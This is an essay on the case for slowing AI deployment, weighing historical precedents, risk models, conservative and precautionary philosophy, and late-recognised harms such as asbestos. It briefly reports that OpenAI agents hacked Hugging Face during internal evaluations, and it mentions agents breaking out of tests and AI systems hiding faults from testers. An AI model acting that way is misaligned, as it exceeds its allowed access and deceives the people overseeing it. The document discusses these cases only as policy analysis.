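# Reasons for slowing AI deployment: historical precedent and risk models compared

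## What slowing AI deployment means and what a case for it must show

Slowing AI deployment means putting AI systems to use later, or among fewer people, than their makers could. Proposals range from a few extra weeks of testing before a product launch to an indefinite ban on building more capable systems. The idea reached the US Senate in the spring of 2023, soon after OpenAI released its language model GPT-4. It returned with stronger backing in the second half of 2026, when the heads of the largest AI companies began to call for slower progress.

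People who favour delay mostly argue from history or from estimates of risk. Some look at what happened when societies quickly adopted earlier technologies, such as nuclear weapons or social media. Others estimate the probability of catastrophe and weigh it against the downsides of waiting. Both kinds of argument are hard to judge until it is clear what would slow down, because halting training is very different from postponing a product launch.

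### Where the delay falls

Someone can hold back an AI system at four points. The first is training, the long computation that produces the model. The second is use inside the company, where staff test the model, write code with it and increasingly use it to develop its successor. The third is release to customers, either a select few or the general public. The fourth is adoption by society, as hospitals, schools and employers start using the system. Deployment covers everything after training, including use inside the company, while training is part of development.

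At the training stage, the signatories of a March 2023 open letter, which Daily Nous reprinted in *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023), asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Kahn (2026) reported that OpenAI stopped a training run for about two weeks in 2026 after its agents hacked the code-sharing site Hugging Face. At the release stage, Anthropic at first refused to make its model Mythos public, according to Fortune. Slowing adoption means setting rules for particular uses, such as an age limit for chatbots or tight restrictions on medical advice from a machine.

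Two proposals, made three years apart, show why the stage matters. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University and a long-standing critic of current AI, signed the 2023 letter. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023) records a Senate hearing that May at which Senator Josh Hawley asked Marcus whether he endorsed the six-month moratorium. Marcus said he had signed "spiritually, not literally" and wanted a moratorium on "deployment until we have good safety cases". A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended use. Marcus was concerned about systems that reach about a hundred million people with no outside review. He did not want to pause research, which he said the country needed to keep pace with foreign rivals.

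Marcus, in *Replies to Senate Queries* (2023), expanded on the idea a month later. He compared large deployments to clinical trials of new medicines. The company would submit its safety case to outside experts, who would examine it and could ask for more data and further safeguards. A small deployment for research would need little more than registration.

Elon Musk, the head of the AI company xAI, made a similar-sounding suggestion in September 2026. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had just published an essay asking the industry to slow down. Outlook India reported that Musk agreed but said research itself was unlikely to slow, while companies could choose to withhold new capabilities from public deployment.

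Both men would let research continue and restrict only release. Marcus wanted outside reviewers to decide when to lift the restriction, whereas Musk spoke of a choice for the companies. The larger difference is between the harms that Marcus and Amodei were responding to. Most of the dangers Marcus described to the senators arise when a system reaches the public: false medical advice, invented accusations, and persuasion of voters at scale. Withholding the system would prevent most of that harm. Amodei's essay was about AI that speeds up the building of more AI, and about agents that break out of tests, both of which can happen before any release. *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026) points out that the Hugging Face intrusion began in internal cybersecurity evaluations. The models were running with fewer safeguards than OpenAI applies to the systems it releases, and withholding them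 from the public would not have prevented the intrusion.

When Hawley asked in 2023 whether deployment meant making a system available to the public, Marcus said yes. That definition was reasonable at the time, but it leaves out development, the stage that has since caused the most alarm. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said companies had designed their earlier safety frameworks mainly around deploying finished models, according to Hindustan Times' *Sam Altman reveals ‘two ways AI progress could go very badly’*. He said the industry now needs tools for the development stage as well. OpenAI has begun to prepare safety cases before some training runs.

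If developers stop releasing AI systems but continue their research, only they will have the strongest systems. Withholding could therefore also contribute to one of the two dangers Altman named, that a single company or country ends up with too much power.

### Staged release, pacing, pause and ban

Proposals also differ in strength. The mildest is staged release, in which the developer opens a system to increasingly large groups, or for increasingly wide uses, with a check before each step. Marcus outlined a version for the senators in which a system would go to a million or ten million people, but not to a hundred million or a billion. He said of the risks that "you might find them out sooner". The system still reaches everyone in the end if the checks go well.

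Pacing means limiting how fast AI capabilities advance while development continues. Amodei wrote that it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", as quoted in The Indian Express. He suggested limits on computing power for training, the nature of training runs, and the use of AI inside companies to improve AI. Altman said it means progress should be slower than it otherwise could be.

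A pause is a temporary halt to training or deployment that ends either on a set date or when a condition is met. Altman objected to the 2023 letter because it proposed a "calendar clock pause". He did not object to delay itself, and told the senators that OpenAI had waited more than six months after training GPT-4 before deploying it. But he questioned whether everyone would pause for another six months when the first six ended, and preferred standards that a model must pass. Marcus's moratorium on deployment is also conditional, since it ends when a good safety case exists. The letter's signatories combined the two approaches by asking for a pause of at least six months, during which laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols.

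A ban has no set end. In *If AI scaling is to be shut down*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson contrasted the six-month proposal with that of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who wanted the training of ever larger models to stop entirely until someone solves the alignment problem of getting AI systems to do reliably what people intend. Yudkowsky's proposal is formally a pause with a condition, but in practice it comes close to a ban because nobody can say when the condition will be met or how anyone would know.

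The ordering from mild to severe holds only between measures of the same breadth. According to The Times of Israel's *The problem with slowing down AI*, Amodei thinks governments could most easily agree to ban narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. He expects a "speed limit" on self-improving AI to be much harder to agree on. The speed limit is nominally the weaker measure, but it would affect the central business of every leading laboratory, whereas the ban would forbid only uses that few people would miss.

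### Four conditions

Whatever the measure and the stage, a case for delay has to show four things:

1. Moving at the present speed risks some harm.
2. Extra time would reduce that harm.
3. The reduction is worth the cost of waiting.
4. People can carry out the delay without making matters worse.

For example, suppose a patient needs a heart operation that kills 4 patients in 100, and surgeons expect to have a gentler method in a year that kills 1 in 100 (the figures are invented). The first condition clearly holds. The second holds if the new method arrives, which is less certain than it sounds. If surgeons can perfect it only by operating, and every hospital postpones, nothing will have improved after a year.

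The third is arithmetic. If the untreated disease kills 2 patients in 100 over the year, and the later operation kills 1 percent of the remaining 98, waiting leads to just under 3 deaths in 100. Operating now leads to 4, so the patient should wait. If the disease kills 5 in 100, waiting leads to almost 6 deaths, and the patient should have the operation now. The two choices are equally risky when the disease kills about 3 in 100. The operation's risks are the same in both cases, so knowing them is not enough to decide whether to wait.

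The fourth condition concerns everyone else. A patient who hears "come back next year" may go to a worse clinic that will operate tomorrow.

With AI, the second condition has divided people who agree about the first. Amodei did not sign the 2023 letter. He says that models then could not act coherently in the world, and that slowing down to study their alignment would have been like learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. By 2026 he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment. On his account, the value of a delay depends on when it comes, because that determines what people can learn or build during it. Marcus proposed using the time differently. Commonweal, which took up his proposal in an editorial, wanted the months used to set up a federal agency, pass laws against AI-generated misinformation and prepare for the loss of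 jobs. Little of that work depends on how capable the models are, so Amodei's objection to slowing in 2023 hardly applies to it.

On the third condition, Altman has said that pacing "will be well worth this cost", meaning the time and resources that developers spend on evaluations, monitoring and safety cases. Slowing down also hurts people who would have benefited sooner. Amodei acknowledges this in a passage quoted in NDTV's *Musk, Altman Say They Agree With Anthropic CEO On Slowing Down AI* (2026), saying that not building the technology deprives humanity of benefits. The comparison with surgery makes the case for waiting look stronger than it is, because a surgical patient bears both the risk of the operation and the risk of delay, and can choose between them. With AI, the people who lose by waiting may not be the people whom waiting protects, and neither group has been asked.

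Most political resistance concerns the fourth condition. In September 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said "We can't pause" because China would not, and if China pulled ahead "then nothing else matters" (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). Someone could accept the first three conditions and still hold this view. Senator Cory Booker made a related objection in 2023, that no body existed to enforce a pause. Marcus agreed that a pause was not realistic, and had signed the letter to draw attention to the problem. In his newsletter he also noted a practical flaw in the letter. OpenAI had published no details of GPT-4's design or training data, so it was unclear how anyone would know whether a new system was more powerful.

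The strength of Bessent's objection depends on whether a country slows training or release. A country that stops training loses ground directly, but one that trains as before and releases more slowly loses much less. Marcus gave roughly this answer when Senator Richard Blumenthal warned that the world would not wait. The answer works less well for companies, since one that releases late still loses customers to a rival.

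### What a precedent supplies and what a risk model supplies

A precedent is a past technology whose introduction someone offers as evidence about AI. Its strength is that the outcome is known. At the 2023 hearing, Hawley asked whether AI would be like the printing press or the atom bomb, and admitted that he did not know. Historians can describe in detail what followed each invention, but they can't tell him which one AI resembles.

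The witnesses ran into the same difficulty. Altman expected AI to lead to better jobs, as earlier technologies had. Marcus accepted that history but did not expect it to repeat: "I think this one's gonna be different." They switched positions when the precedent was social media. Marcus cited it as a case where governments had acted too slowly and bad decisions had become permanent. Altman, asked about elections, replied that "this is not social media", since a chatbot helps one user write something and does not itself spread it. Each had a reason for his distinction, but each accepted the precedent that helped him and rejected the other. This is easy to do when people agree on the facts and dispute only how similar the cases are.

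Precedents can bear on any of the four conditions. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* applies two precedents to the fourth condition. In 1975, scientists meeting at Asilomar in California kept research on new DNA techniques from getting ahead of what they knew about its safety. Boeing, under pressure to catch up with Airbus, hid the limitations of its 737 Max, and people died. The article argues that AI companies, with fortunes at stake, are closer to Boeing's position than to the scientists'.

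A risk model is an explicit set of assumptions, usually with numbers, from which a probability of harm or a best speed of deployment follows. It needs no analogy, because it is about AI from the start. In the simplest version, let *p* be the probability of catastrophe if deployment goes ahead now, *q* the probability after a delay, *L* the size of the loss and *C* the cost of waiting. Delay is worthwhile when

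(*p* − *q*) × *L* > *C*.

The conclusion follows strictly, but each letter in it stands for an assumption that may be wrong. An argument for delay can also leave most of these assumptions out, as the Commonweal editorial does. It reports a survey in which half of the AI researchers who answered saw at least a 10 percent chance that future AI would cause humanity's extinction or subjugation, and comments that most people would steer clear of anything with a 10 percent chance of killing or crippling them. But a patient will accept an operation with those odds if the disease is bad enough. The survey supplies only a value for *p*. If a delay would not change the danger, then *q* equals *p*, the left side is zero, and no loss is large enough to justify waiting. If a delay would reduce the danger from 10 percent to 9, it is worth a hundredth of *L*, which may be a great deal when the loss is human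 extinction.

The same editorial also invokes the Bomb, so a single short text can rest on both a precedent and a risk model. The two need different checks. Anyone can usually look up the facts of a precedent, so the main question is whether they apply to AI. A risk model is already about AI, but readers need to know where its numbers came from. Since 2023 a third kind of evidence has accumulated, the recorded behaviour of AI systems themselves, and Sharma partly credits it for the change of mind among company heads. Incidents like the one at Hugging Face are direct observations of AI, though only of the systems that exist so far.

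### The position in December 2026

The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI have all backed some form of slowing, most of them in response to the first of Amodei's essays on the subject. President Donald Trump opposes strong regulation. *Sam Altman urges caution on AI* (Raj, 2026) reports that Trump has said the United States could put "guardrails" on AI, but wants above all to keep its lead over China because "whoever wins AI wins". Since August the government has had a voluntary security review for advanced models before their release, but NDTV found its terms still unclear in September. Bills before Congress would regulate frontier models, the most capable at a given time.

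## Conservative and precautionary arguments for gradual change

Some arguments for slow change long predate AI and don't depend on a single close precedent or a calculated risk. Conservatives argue that people should change a working society gradually because nobody understands it well enough to rebuild it quickly. Precautionary thinkers, who mostly had nuclear power, chemicals and genetic engineering in mind, argue that people should act on warnings of grave damage before they are proven. Since 2025, American conservatives have returned to the older texts to judge AI and have drawn opposite conclusions from them.

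### What institutions know

The classic statement comes from Edmund Burke, in *Reflections on the Revolution in France*, a book the Irish-born politician published in November 1790. France's National Assembly was then replacing the country's old provinces, courts and laws with new ones that it had designed from first principles. Burke's case against it has four steps:

1. Institutions embody more knowledge than any one person has. Burke thought each man's "private stock of reason" was small, and that people do better to draw on what nations have learned over the ages.
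2. Some of what keeps a society prosperous is hard to see. A passage from Burke in *Prudential Statecraft and the True Social Contract* speaks of "obscure and almost latent causes" that look trivial and may turn out to be essential.
3. The effects of a change can arrive late. For that reason Burke denied that a short experience could teach anyone how to reform a state.
4. Destruction is quicker than repair. Rage can pull down more in half an hour, Burke wrote, than foresight can build up in a hundred years.

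So reformers should keep the useful parts of an old institution, fit new parts to them, and watch the effect of each change before making the next. Burke expected the complaint that this might take many years, and replied, "Without question it might; and it ought." He also valued time because it lets other people improve a plan. He wrote that every plan he had seen had gained from the remarks of people much less able than its author.

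The strength of Burke's argument for gradual change depends on how good the existing institutions are. Philosophy Now's *Edmund Burke and the Politics of Reform* points out that the Britain he admired had an active parliament, a freer press than its neighbours and some openness to reform, so it had a lot to preserve. His argument is less persuasive to people who are badly served by present arrangements.

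The English essayist G. K. Chesterton turned this idea into a rule in his 1929 collection *The Thing*. In his example, a reformer finds a fence across a road and wants to remove it because he sees no use for it. A wiser reformer refuses to let him until he can say what the fence was for. The rule is milder than people sometimes make it sound, since it forbids nothing permanently and anyone who does the research can meet its condition.

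Chesterton's rule about fences is hard to apply to AI because AI companies rarely remove established practices themselves. They sell a product, and old practices disappear as customers adjust. A law firm might hand document review to an AI system and find ten years later that it has no experienced lawyers, because juniors used to learn the trade by reviewing documents. Nobody at the firm would have decided to abolish training. The rule is meant for someone deciding whether to end a practice, and the hospitals, schools and employers that adopt AI come closest to making that decision. They know what their own practices are for, or can find out, whereas a developer learns nothing about this by delaying a training run for six months.

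### The innovator's burden of proof

In "On Being Conservative" (1956), the English philosopher Michael Oakeshott was concerned with innovation of every kind, not just revolutions. By "conservative" he meant a temperament, that of someone who enjoys what is already there and does not feel deprived when nothing new turns up. Liberty Fund's *On Being a Conservative Philosopher* (2024) notes that the word can also simply refer to right-wing political views.

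*Oakeshott On Conservatism, Cont'd* (Pollack, 2009) reproduces the central passage. Oakeshott's premise is that the total change is always larger than the change someone designed. An improvement also creates a new situation that nobody can fully foresee, and the people who gain from it are often not the people who lose. Because innovation brings certain loss and only possible gain, he concludes that the innovator has to show that the change will probably do good on the whole. He considers change that grows out of a situation safer than change imposed on it, and a remedy for a specific defect better than a scheme for general improvement and far better than a vision of perfection. He favors a slow pace, with pauses to observe and adjust, and a moment when the side effects will be easiest to contain.

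These tests distinguish between uses of AI that a general pause would treat alike. Software that flags possible tumours in a hospital short of radiologists addresses a specific defect, and the hospital can stop using it. A plan to transform the human condition by building a machine that outperforms people at everything is close to what Oakeshott meant by a vision of perfection, and he would have demanded far more justification for it than for the tumour software.

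Oakeshott's argument does not show, however, that the certain loss from a change will be large. Surgeons who adopted ether in the 1840s lost some familiar ways of working, but the loss was tiny beside the gain. Oakeshott also says who must provide the proof but not how much is enough, so a hostile judge could keep raising the standard forever. A commenter on Pollack's page made the political version of this complaint, that conservatives had resisted the end of slavery, votes for women and civil rights. Pollack replied that a sensible conservative does not resist a change that careful thought shows to be just. That seems right, but people who suffer under the present arrangement must still wait while others think.

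### The value of what already exists

G. A. Cohen, a Marxist philosopher at Oxford, reached a conservative conclusion without relying on doubts about foresight. Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, defends a bias in favour of keeping valuable things even when something more valuable could replace them. We can value a thing as the particular thing it is, or because of its special relation to us, and in either case a better substitute does not fully replace it. He briefly adds that people should accept some things as given and not try to reshape everything.

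Bader (2013), in *Finding Oneself in the Other*, a review of the book that contains Cohen's essay, writes the idea as an inequality. Let *x* be the value of the existing thing, *y* the value of its replacement, and Δ(*x*) the extra value that *x* has as the particular thing it is. Replacement is right only if

*y* − *x* > Δ(*x*).

Suppose a village school is worth 10 and has an extra value of 3 because it already exists (the figures are invented). An AI-run school worth 12 should not replace it, but one worth 14 should. Bader shows that this reasoning leads to an odd result. If the village wrongly accepts the school worth 12, that school gains its own extra value. If this is also 3, its total is 15, and the village should no longer switch to the school worth 14. Bader presents this as a problem for Cohen's theory. It's also a reason to be patient when deciding when to bring in AI, since a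 mediocre system that arrives early can block a better one.

Bader finds it unclear what Cohen's bias implies when a replacement is inevitable and people can choose only its timing. Cherishing the old thing might require them to delay its end. But Cohen's bias also covers things that will exist in the future, so respect for the replacement might require them to be indifferent about timing. Many people who want to slow AI think its arrival is inevitable, so Cohen's bias supports their case less than that of someone who wants to keep a particular practice, such as teaching by humans, permanently.

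Philosophers still dispute what could justify the bias. Bader doubts that giving existing things extra value captures the idea that they are irreplaceable, and prefers to say that they have a status people must respect. In *Conservatisms about the Valuable* (2021), Nebel sees problems with basing the bias on either a thing's existence or people's attitudes, and defends a version based on how a choice affects the thing itself. *Conservatism Reconsidered* (2022) argues that Cohen's own examples do not favour his thesis over ordinary theories of value, and offers a different example that does.

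None of these four thinkers' arguments depends on the probability of catastrophe, and all would apply to an AI system that everyone knew could not cause one. Burke's argument requires hidden dependencies and slow feedback, and Chesterton's requires a custom whose purpose nobody has worked out. For Oakeshott, ordinary disruption is enough of a loss to justify caution, and the loss Cohen describes occurs even when the new thing is better. A conservative can therefore ignore the dispute over whether the risk of extinction is 1 or 20 percent. However, these arguments do not establish how long a delay should be, and nothing in Burke or Oakeshott helps a regulator choose between an extra week and an extra decade.

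### Acting on the bad forecast

Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher who taught in New York, made a precautionary argument in *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979. He wrote that when the stakes are high, people should give more weight to prophecies of doom than to prophecies of bliss. One reason was that modern technology takes large steps, which leaves less room for mistakes than the small steps of evolution. Technical developments also gather momentum, so people who are free to take the first step may not be free to refuse the next. Finally, Jonas held that no one has the right to gamble with the existence of humanity as a whole.

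Jonas allowed one exception. People may take an extreme gamble to avert a supreme evil, but never to win a supreme good, since humanity can live without the good. Under this rule, a developer could not risk everything for the abundance AI promises, but might be permitted to if they could show that humanity will perish without advanced AI. Some arguments for speed take that form.

Governments and campaigners turned similar thoughts into the precautionary principle, which has weak and strong forms. The Rio Declaration of 1992 contains a weak form. In it, governments agreed that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. This removes an excuse for inaction but still requires counting costs. The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists, lawyers and activists issued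 in the United States in 1998, is stronger. It calls for precautionary measures whenever an activity raises threats of harm to health or the environment, and it puts the burden of proof on the activity's proponent. Oakeshott had also placed the burden on the proponent, but only to show that the change would do good on balance, while some advocates of strong precaution want the proponent to show that it is safe.

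Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who writes about rare events, worked with four co-authors on a narrower version. Their 2014 paper *The Precautionary Principle* limits the principle to ruin, meaning harm that is both total and irreversible, and leaves all other risks to ordinary cost-benefit analysis. The reason is mathematical. If each exposure to a risk brings ruin with probability *p*, the chance of ruin after *n* independent exposures is

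1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each exposure carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of ruin, the chance of ruin is about 10 percent after a hundred exposures and 63 percent after a thousand. Repeating a good bet can therefore make sense for a gambler who can recover from losses, but not for one whom a single loss would ruin, however attractive each bet looks on its own.

This argument holds without an exact value for *p*, but only if the danger persists. If *p* started at one in a thousand and halved with every exposure, the total risk would never reach two in a thousand. Whether the danger persists or shrinks across new generations of AI depends on whether safety methods improve faster than the systems become dangerous, which the formula can't show.

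Whether the precautionary principle applies also depends on what counts as potential ruin. Taleb and his co-authors exempted small-scale nuclear power because an accident stays local, but condemned genetically modified crops because they can spread through a global ecosystem. Many biologists reject that view. An unreliable chatbot in one clinic would clearly cause only local harm. An AI agent that can copy itself across the internet and a single flawed model running in a large share of the world's hospitals and power grids are better candidates for the principle.

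### Conservatives on AI

On 22 May 2025 the US House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing their own AI regulations for ten years. Owen Yingling, a student at the University of Chicago, objected in the magazine Compact that Republicans were siding with people who promise heaven on earth through technology. He cited Oakeshott's preference for "present laughter to utopian bliss". He also noted that Republicans had previously supported narrow rules for new technologies, such as a 2008 law against genetic discrimination. He proposed that the ban on state rules expire after two years, so that Congress would have to reconsider it. The Senate removed the clause that July. Yingling wanted governments to remain able to respond to AI, which does not require AI companies to slow down.

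Another Compact article goes much further. It defines conservatism as preferring the devil you know and calls AI the ultimate devil you don't. It therefore praises Senator Bernie Sanders, a socialist, for proposing a pause on AI development and a permanent ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. The American Mind's *A Conservative Approach to AGI* falls between the two. It borrows Burke's idea of society as a partnership between the dead, the living and the unborn, and concludes that people might choose not to build some capabilities, especially those that could escape human control. But it also calls for the United States to lead a race against China, and does not explain how a country could do both.

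In August 2026, Deseret News published a reply to the commentator Ben Shapiro, who had blamed resistance to AI and data centres on a left that hates innovation. Its author thinks caution is the conservative position. She quotes the philosopher Roger Scruton, who said that good things are "easily destroyed, but not easily created", and defends the Luddites, the English weavers who smashed machines to protect their way of life. She concedes that there is no realistic way to stop AI entirely, and asks for sensible limits through law and social custom.

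Others think Burke would have let the technology spread. Brad Littlejohn's spring 2026 essay *Society is Not Software* describes an unnamed senior official in US government AI policy who argued that lawmakers cannot know in advance what needs regulating. The official said they should let AI spread at its own pace and pass laws against specific harms as these appear, such as chatbots coaching people towards suicide. The official called this epistemic humility and a kind of Burkean conservatism.

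Littlejohn answers that the official is treating society like software. A programmer can easily fix a bug with a patch, so it makes sense to release early and see what breaks. Changes to society are harder to reverse. People lose skills they stop using. Littlejohn, who works on child safety online, reports that millions of parents now resist phone bans in schools because they have come to expect constant contact with their children. The companies that gained most from the technology have become rich enough to block reform, and the US Congress, which the founders designed to be slow, cannot keep up. By the time lawmakers identify a harm, only drastic laws may make much difference.

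Littlejohn and the official are each partly right about Burke. Littlejohn says that Burke saw the past as the source of experience and had no wish to experiment on the body politic. Burke did mock reformers who would "cut up the infant for the sake of an experiment". But he also called the reform of a state an experimental science, and wrote that slow progress allows people to deal with hidden evils as they arise, which is close to what the official said. The official leaves out the slowness. Burke wanted people to see the result of one step before they took another, and he warned that results may be late. If the effects of chatbots on children take five years to show, a company that releases a new model every few months is not waiting for results as Burke wanted.

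Littlejohn's evidence about phones and social media is more useful than his quotations because it concerns whether mistakes can be corrected later. It does not settle the matter for AI. Some schools have banned phones despite parents' opposition, and software that a hospital buys under contract may be easier to give up than a network that all of a teenager's friends use. Littlejohn does not recommend that government license every new technology before release, because he doubts that federal officials have more inherited wisdom than AI researchers. A consistent conservative has to make that concession, since a new licensing agency is also an innovation and Oakeshott puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes one.

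The Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) concerns "safeguarding the human person in the time of Artificial Intelligence". Leo signed it on 15 May, exactly 135 years after Leo XIII issued *Rerum Novarum*, the Catholic Church's response to industrial capitalism. In that letter, Leo XIII demanded fair wages, rest and the right of workers to form associations, but he did not ask factory owners to install machines more slowly. Safeguarding the person could likewise mean firmer rules at the present speed rather than slower deployment, so anyone who cites the new letter in favour of delay has to show that it supports slowing down.

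### How the Amish try out a technology

The Amish, a Christian group in North America, have collectively delayed adopting new technology for over a century. Each local congregation decides which devices to allow, mainly by their effect on family and community life, and revises its rules over time. Kevin Kelly, a technology writer who visited several settlements, describes the process in *What Technology Wants* (2010). A member who wants to try a new device asks the bishop for permission. The bishop may agree, on the condition that the member will give it up if the community decides against it. Neighbours then watch how the device affects the member's household and work.

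The telephone is the best-known case. Some Amish families in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, had phones at home in the early 1900s. Around 1910 the church told them to remove the phones, partly because of gossip and partly because members who can call each other visit less. Many congregations later accepted shared phones in small sheds away from the house, so people could call a doctor or a supplier without having a phone interrupt dinner. Trial use had taught the community what to avoid, and it had found a form of the technology that suited it.

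This is close to what Burke recommended, and it works because of conditions that are mostly absent for AI. An Amish congregation is small enough to see the effects of a trial, its members largely agree on what they are protecting, and the bishop can end the trial. It also studies technologies that outsiders have already invented and used, so those outsiders bear most of the early risk. A school district or a hospital could copy much of this procedure for AI tools, but it would not be protected from harms that start elsewhere. For example, a congregation that refuses computers still suffers if an AI-assisted attack shuts down the hospital in the next town.

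### Delay has victims too

Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, made the best-known objection to strong precaution in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He argued that there are risks on every side, so a principle that forbids risky steps forbids all steps, including regulation. Slow drug approval protects some patients from dangerous drugs but deprives others of good ones. A country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal. Sunstein argued that people believe the principle guides them only because they notice some dangers and overlook others, usually existing ones. Applied to AI, strong precaution would forbid both releasing a system that might give deadly advice and withholding one that might catch a fatal illness.

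The weak form avoids this objection only because it demands so little. A better reply is to restrict strong precaution to catastrophe, as Taleb and his co-authors do. Sunstein accepts a similar rule, which he calls an anti-catastrophe principle. Under it, regulators who cannot assign probabilities should give special attention to the worst outcomes. The risks of delay and of deployment then differ, because when a medicine is late, people die, perhaps a great many, but humanity survives and can still use the medicine afterwards.

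The reply fails if delay could also bring ruin, which is roughly what Treasury Secretary Bessent's warning about China amounts to. Anyone who accepts this faces a possible catastrophe either way, and the precautionary principle gives them no way to choose. Someone then has to estimate which catastrophe is more likely and how much a delay would change the odds, although the principle seemed to make such estimates unnecessary.

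### Safety by trial and error

Aaron Wildavsky, an American political scientist, attacked precaution on different grounds in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He thought that the same activity usually brings both danger and safety. Jogging, for example, raises the risk of a heart attack during the run but lowers it over the rest of the week, so a rule against the first risk would destroy the larger benefit. Wildavsky objected to "trial without error", the demand that nobody try anything until its safety is certain, because societies learn what is safe largely by trying things and correcting the errors, and often cannot learn it any other way. Economists call a version of this learning by doing. Wildavsky also held that societies should usually spend less on anticipating particular dangers and more on resilience, the general capacity to recover from surprises, which grows with wealth and knowledge.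 He argued that many feared dangers never arrive, and that the money spent preventing them is then wasted.

AI companies have long worked this way. Littlejohn describes OpenAI's policy of "iterative deployment" as releasing a model at scale, seeing what happens and adjusting. One advantage is that millions of users find faults a test team would miss.

The main counterargument to Wildavsky came from the philosopher Robert Goodin, who said of nuclear power that trial and error is suitable only if the errors are small and people can recognise and correct them promptly. Wildavsky replied that preventing trials does not remove large errors, because a society that has learned less is less able to cope with them. This is a serious answer for nuclear power or chemicals, but it is weaker for any AI failure that nobody could correct, because resilience depends on someone being left to recover.

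Goodin's conditions can sort AI uses reasonably well. If a customer-service bot invents a refund policy, the mistake is small, someone complains within days and the company fixes it. Slow damage to children's ability to concentrate would fail the condition that errors be noticed promptly, and an AI system that hides its faults during testing would fail the condition that they be recognized at all. Wildavsky's case for speed works for the bot but weakens as uses fit the conditions less well. Small trials can also supply much of the learning he wanted without exposing everyone, so his argument supports experiments more clearly than release to a hundred million people.

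### The reversal test

The Oxford philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord suspected that many objections to change are merely a preference for the status quo. In *The Reversal Test* (2006), they proposed asking people who think it would be bad to increase some quantity whether it would be good to decrease it. Anyone who thinks both changes would be bad must explain why the present level is the best one. Without such an explanation, there is reason to suspect status quo bias. Bostrom and Ord had in mind human intelligence, which many people would not want to raise by medical means and nobody wants to lower.

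The result of applying the reversal test to AI depends on the quantity tested. If it is the pace of deployment, advocates of delay pass easily, because they think slowing down would be good. People who object to any change of pace, faster or slower, need to explain why competition among a handful of companies should have produced the right speed.

The test is harder for conservatives to answer when it is applied to the amount of AI in use. Someone may oppose bringing AI into a hospital and also oppose removing it from one that has used it for years. This can be reasonable, as Bostrom and Ord allow, because change in either direction is disruptive. Staff have to retrain, and things go wrong in the meantime. Bostrom and Ord devised a second test to exclude this disruption. In it, a poison in the water supply threatens to lower everyone's intelligence, and doctors cancel the effect with a permanent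 treatment. Years later the poison disappears, so intelligence will rise unless somebody acts to prevent it. Few people would want to prevent it, which suggests that they don't object to the higher level itself.

The same can be done with AI. Suppose hospitals adopt AI diagnosis during a shortage of doctors to keep care from getting worse. When the doctors return, care will become better than it ever was if the hospitals keep using the AI. A person who would not switch it off at that point probably has no objection to AI diagnosis itself, only to the upheaval of introducing it. That objection is a reason to introduce AI carefully and perhaps slowly, but not to refuse it permanently.

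Cohen's defenders can answer that some attachment to existing things is not a bias. Nebel argued in 2015 that preferring the status quo can be fully rational when existing things have a value that their substitutes lack. *Warrants to conserve* (2021) claims to avoid the charge of bias by basing the reason to conserve a thing on its qualities, not on the fact that it came first. In the hospital, this might justify keeping a doctor's long relationship with a patient even if a machine gave better advice, but it would not justify keeping the waiting list.

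## Technologies whose harms were recognised late

Burke warned that the effects of a change can appear late. People who want to slow AI often illustrate this with products that spread widely before governments accepted that they were dangerous. Asbestos, leaded petrol and chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases once used in spray cans and refrigerators, are among the best-known examples.

The main collection of such cases is the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*. The first volume, published in 2001, had 14 cases. A second followed in 2013, with 20 case studies according to IISD (2013). For the first volume, the editors chose well-known hazards that scientists by then understood well enough for governments' handling of them to be judged. They asked each author when the first credible scientific warning came, what regulators and others did about it, what that cost or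 saved, and what lessons followed. They left out some disasters, such as thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects.

Most of the authors had taken part in the events they described. Joe Farman, who wrote about CFCs, had discovered the hole in the ozone layer. The editors acknowledged that such authors have strong views. Because the editors chose only hazards that turned out to be real, the first volume can show how responses come late but not how often warnings are right.

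### Asbestos

Companies began mining asbestos, a fire-resistant fibrous mineral, at Thetford in Canada in 1879. *Asbestos*, Gee and Greenberg's chapter in the first volume, dates the earliest warning to 1898, when the British factory inspector Lucy Deane reported that the dust was injuring workers' lungs. A year later, a London doctor, Montague Murray, saw a 33-year-old patient who said he was the only survivor of ten people in his workroom. Murray told a government inquiry about him in 1906, but added that factories now took considerable trouble to control dust. Nobody checked what had happened to the other nine workers, and the inquiry did not list asbestos as a cause of industrial disease.

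By 1918 insurers in the United States and Canada were refusing to cover asbestos workers. Britain acted in 1931, after a study of 363 workers found the lung disease asbestosis in 66 percent of those employed for 20 years or more. Its rules were the first of their kind, but they covered only part of the manufacturing process and excluded people who installed asbestos, who were often at greater risk. The authorities brought two prosecutions in 37 years. Britain banned all asbestos in 1998, when use had already fallen considerably. Imports into the European Union were above 800,000 tonnes a year until 1980 but had fallen to 100,000 by 1993.

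Around 2000, researchers expected past asbestos exposure to kill between 250,000 and 400,000 people in the European Union over the following 35 years. Gee and Greenberg also cite a Dutch estimate, from a report for Greenpeace, that banning asbestos in 1965 instead of 1993 would have spared about 34,000 of the 52,600 victims expected in the Netherlands between 1969 and 2030. Most experts had accepted by 1965 that asbestos caused mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen, so the estimate measures the harm from not acting on accepted evidence.

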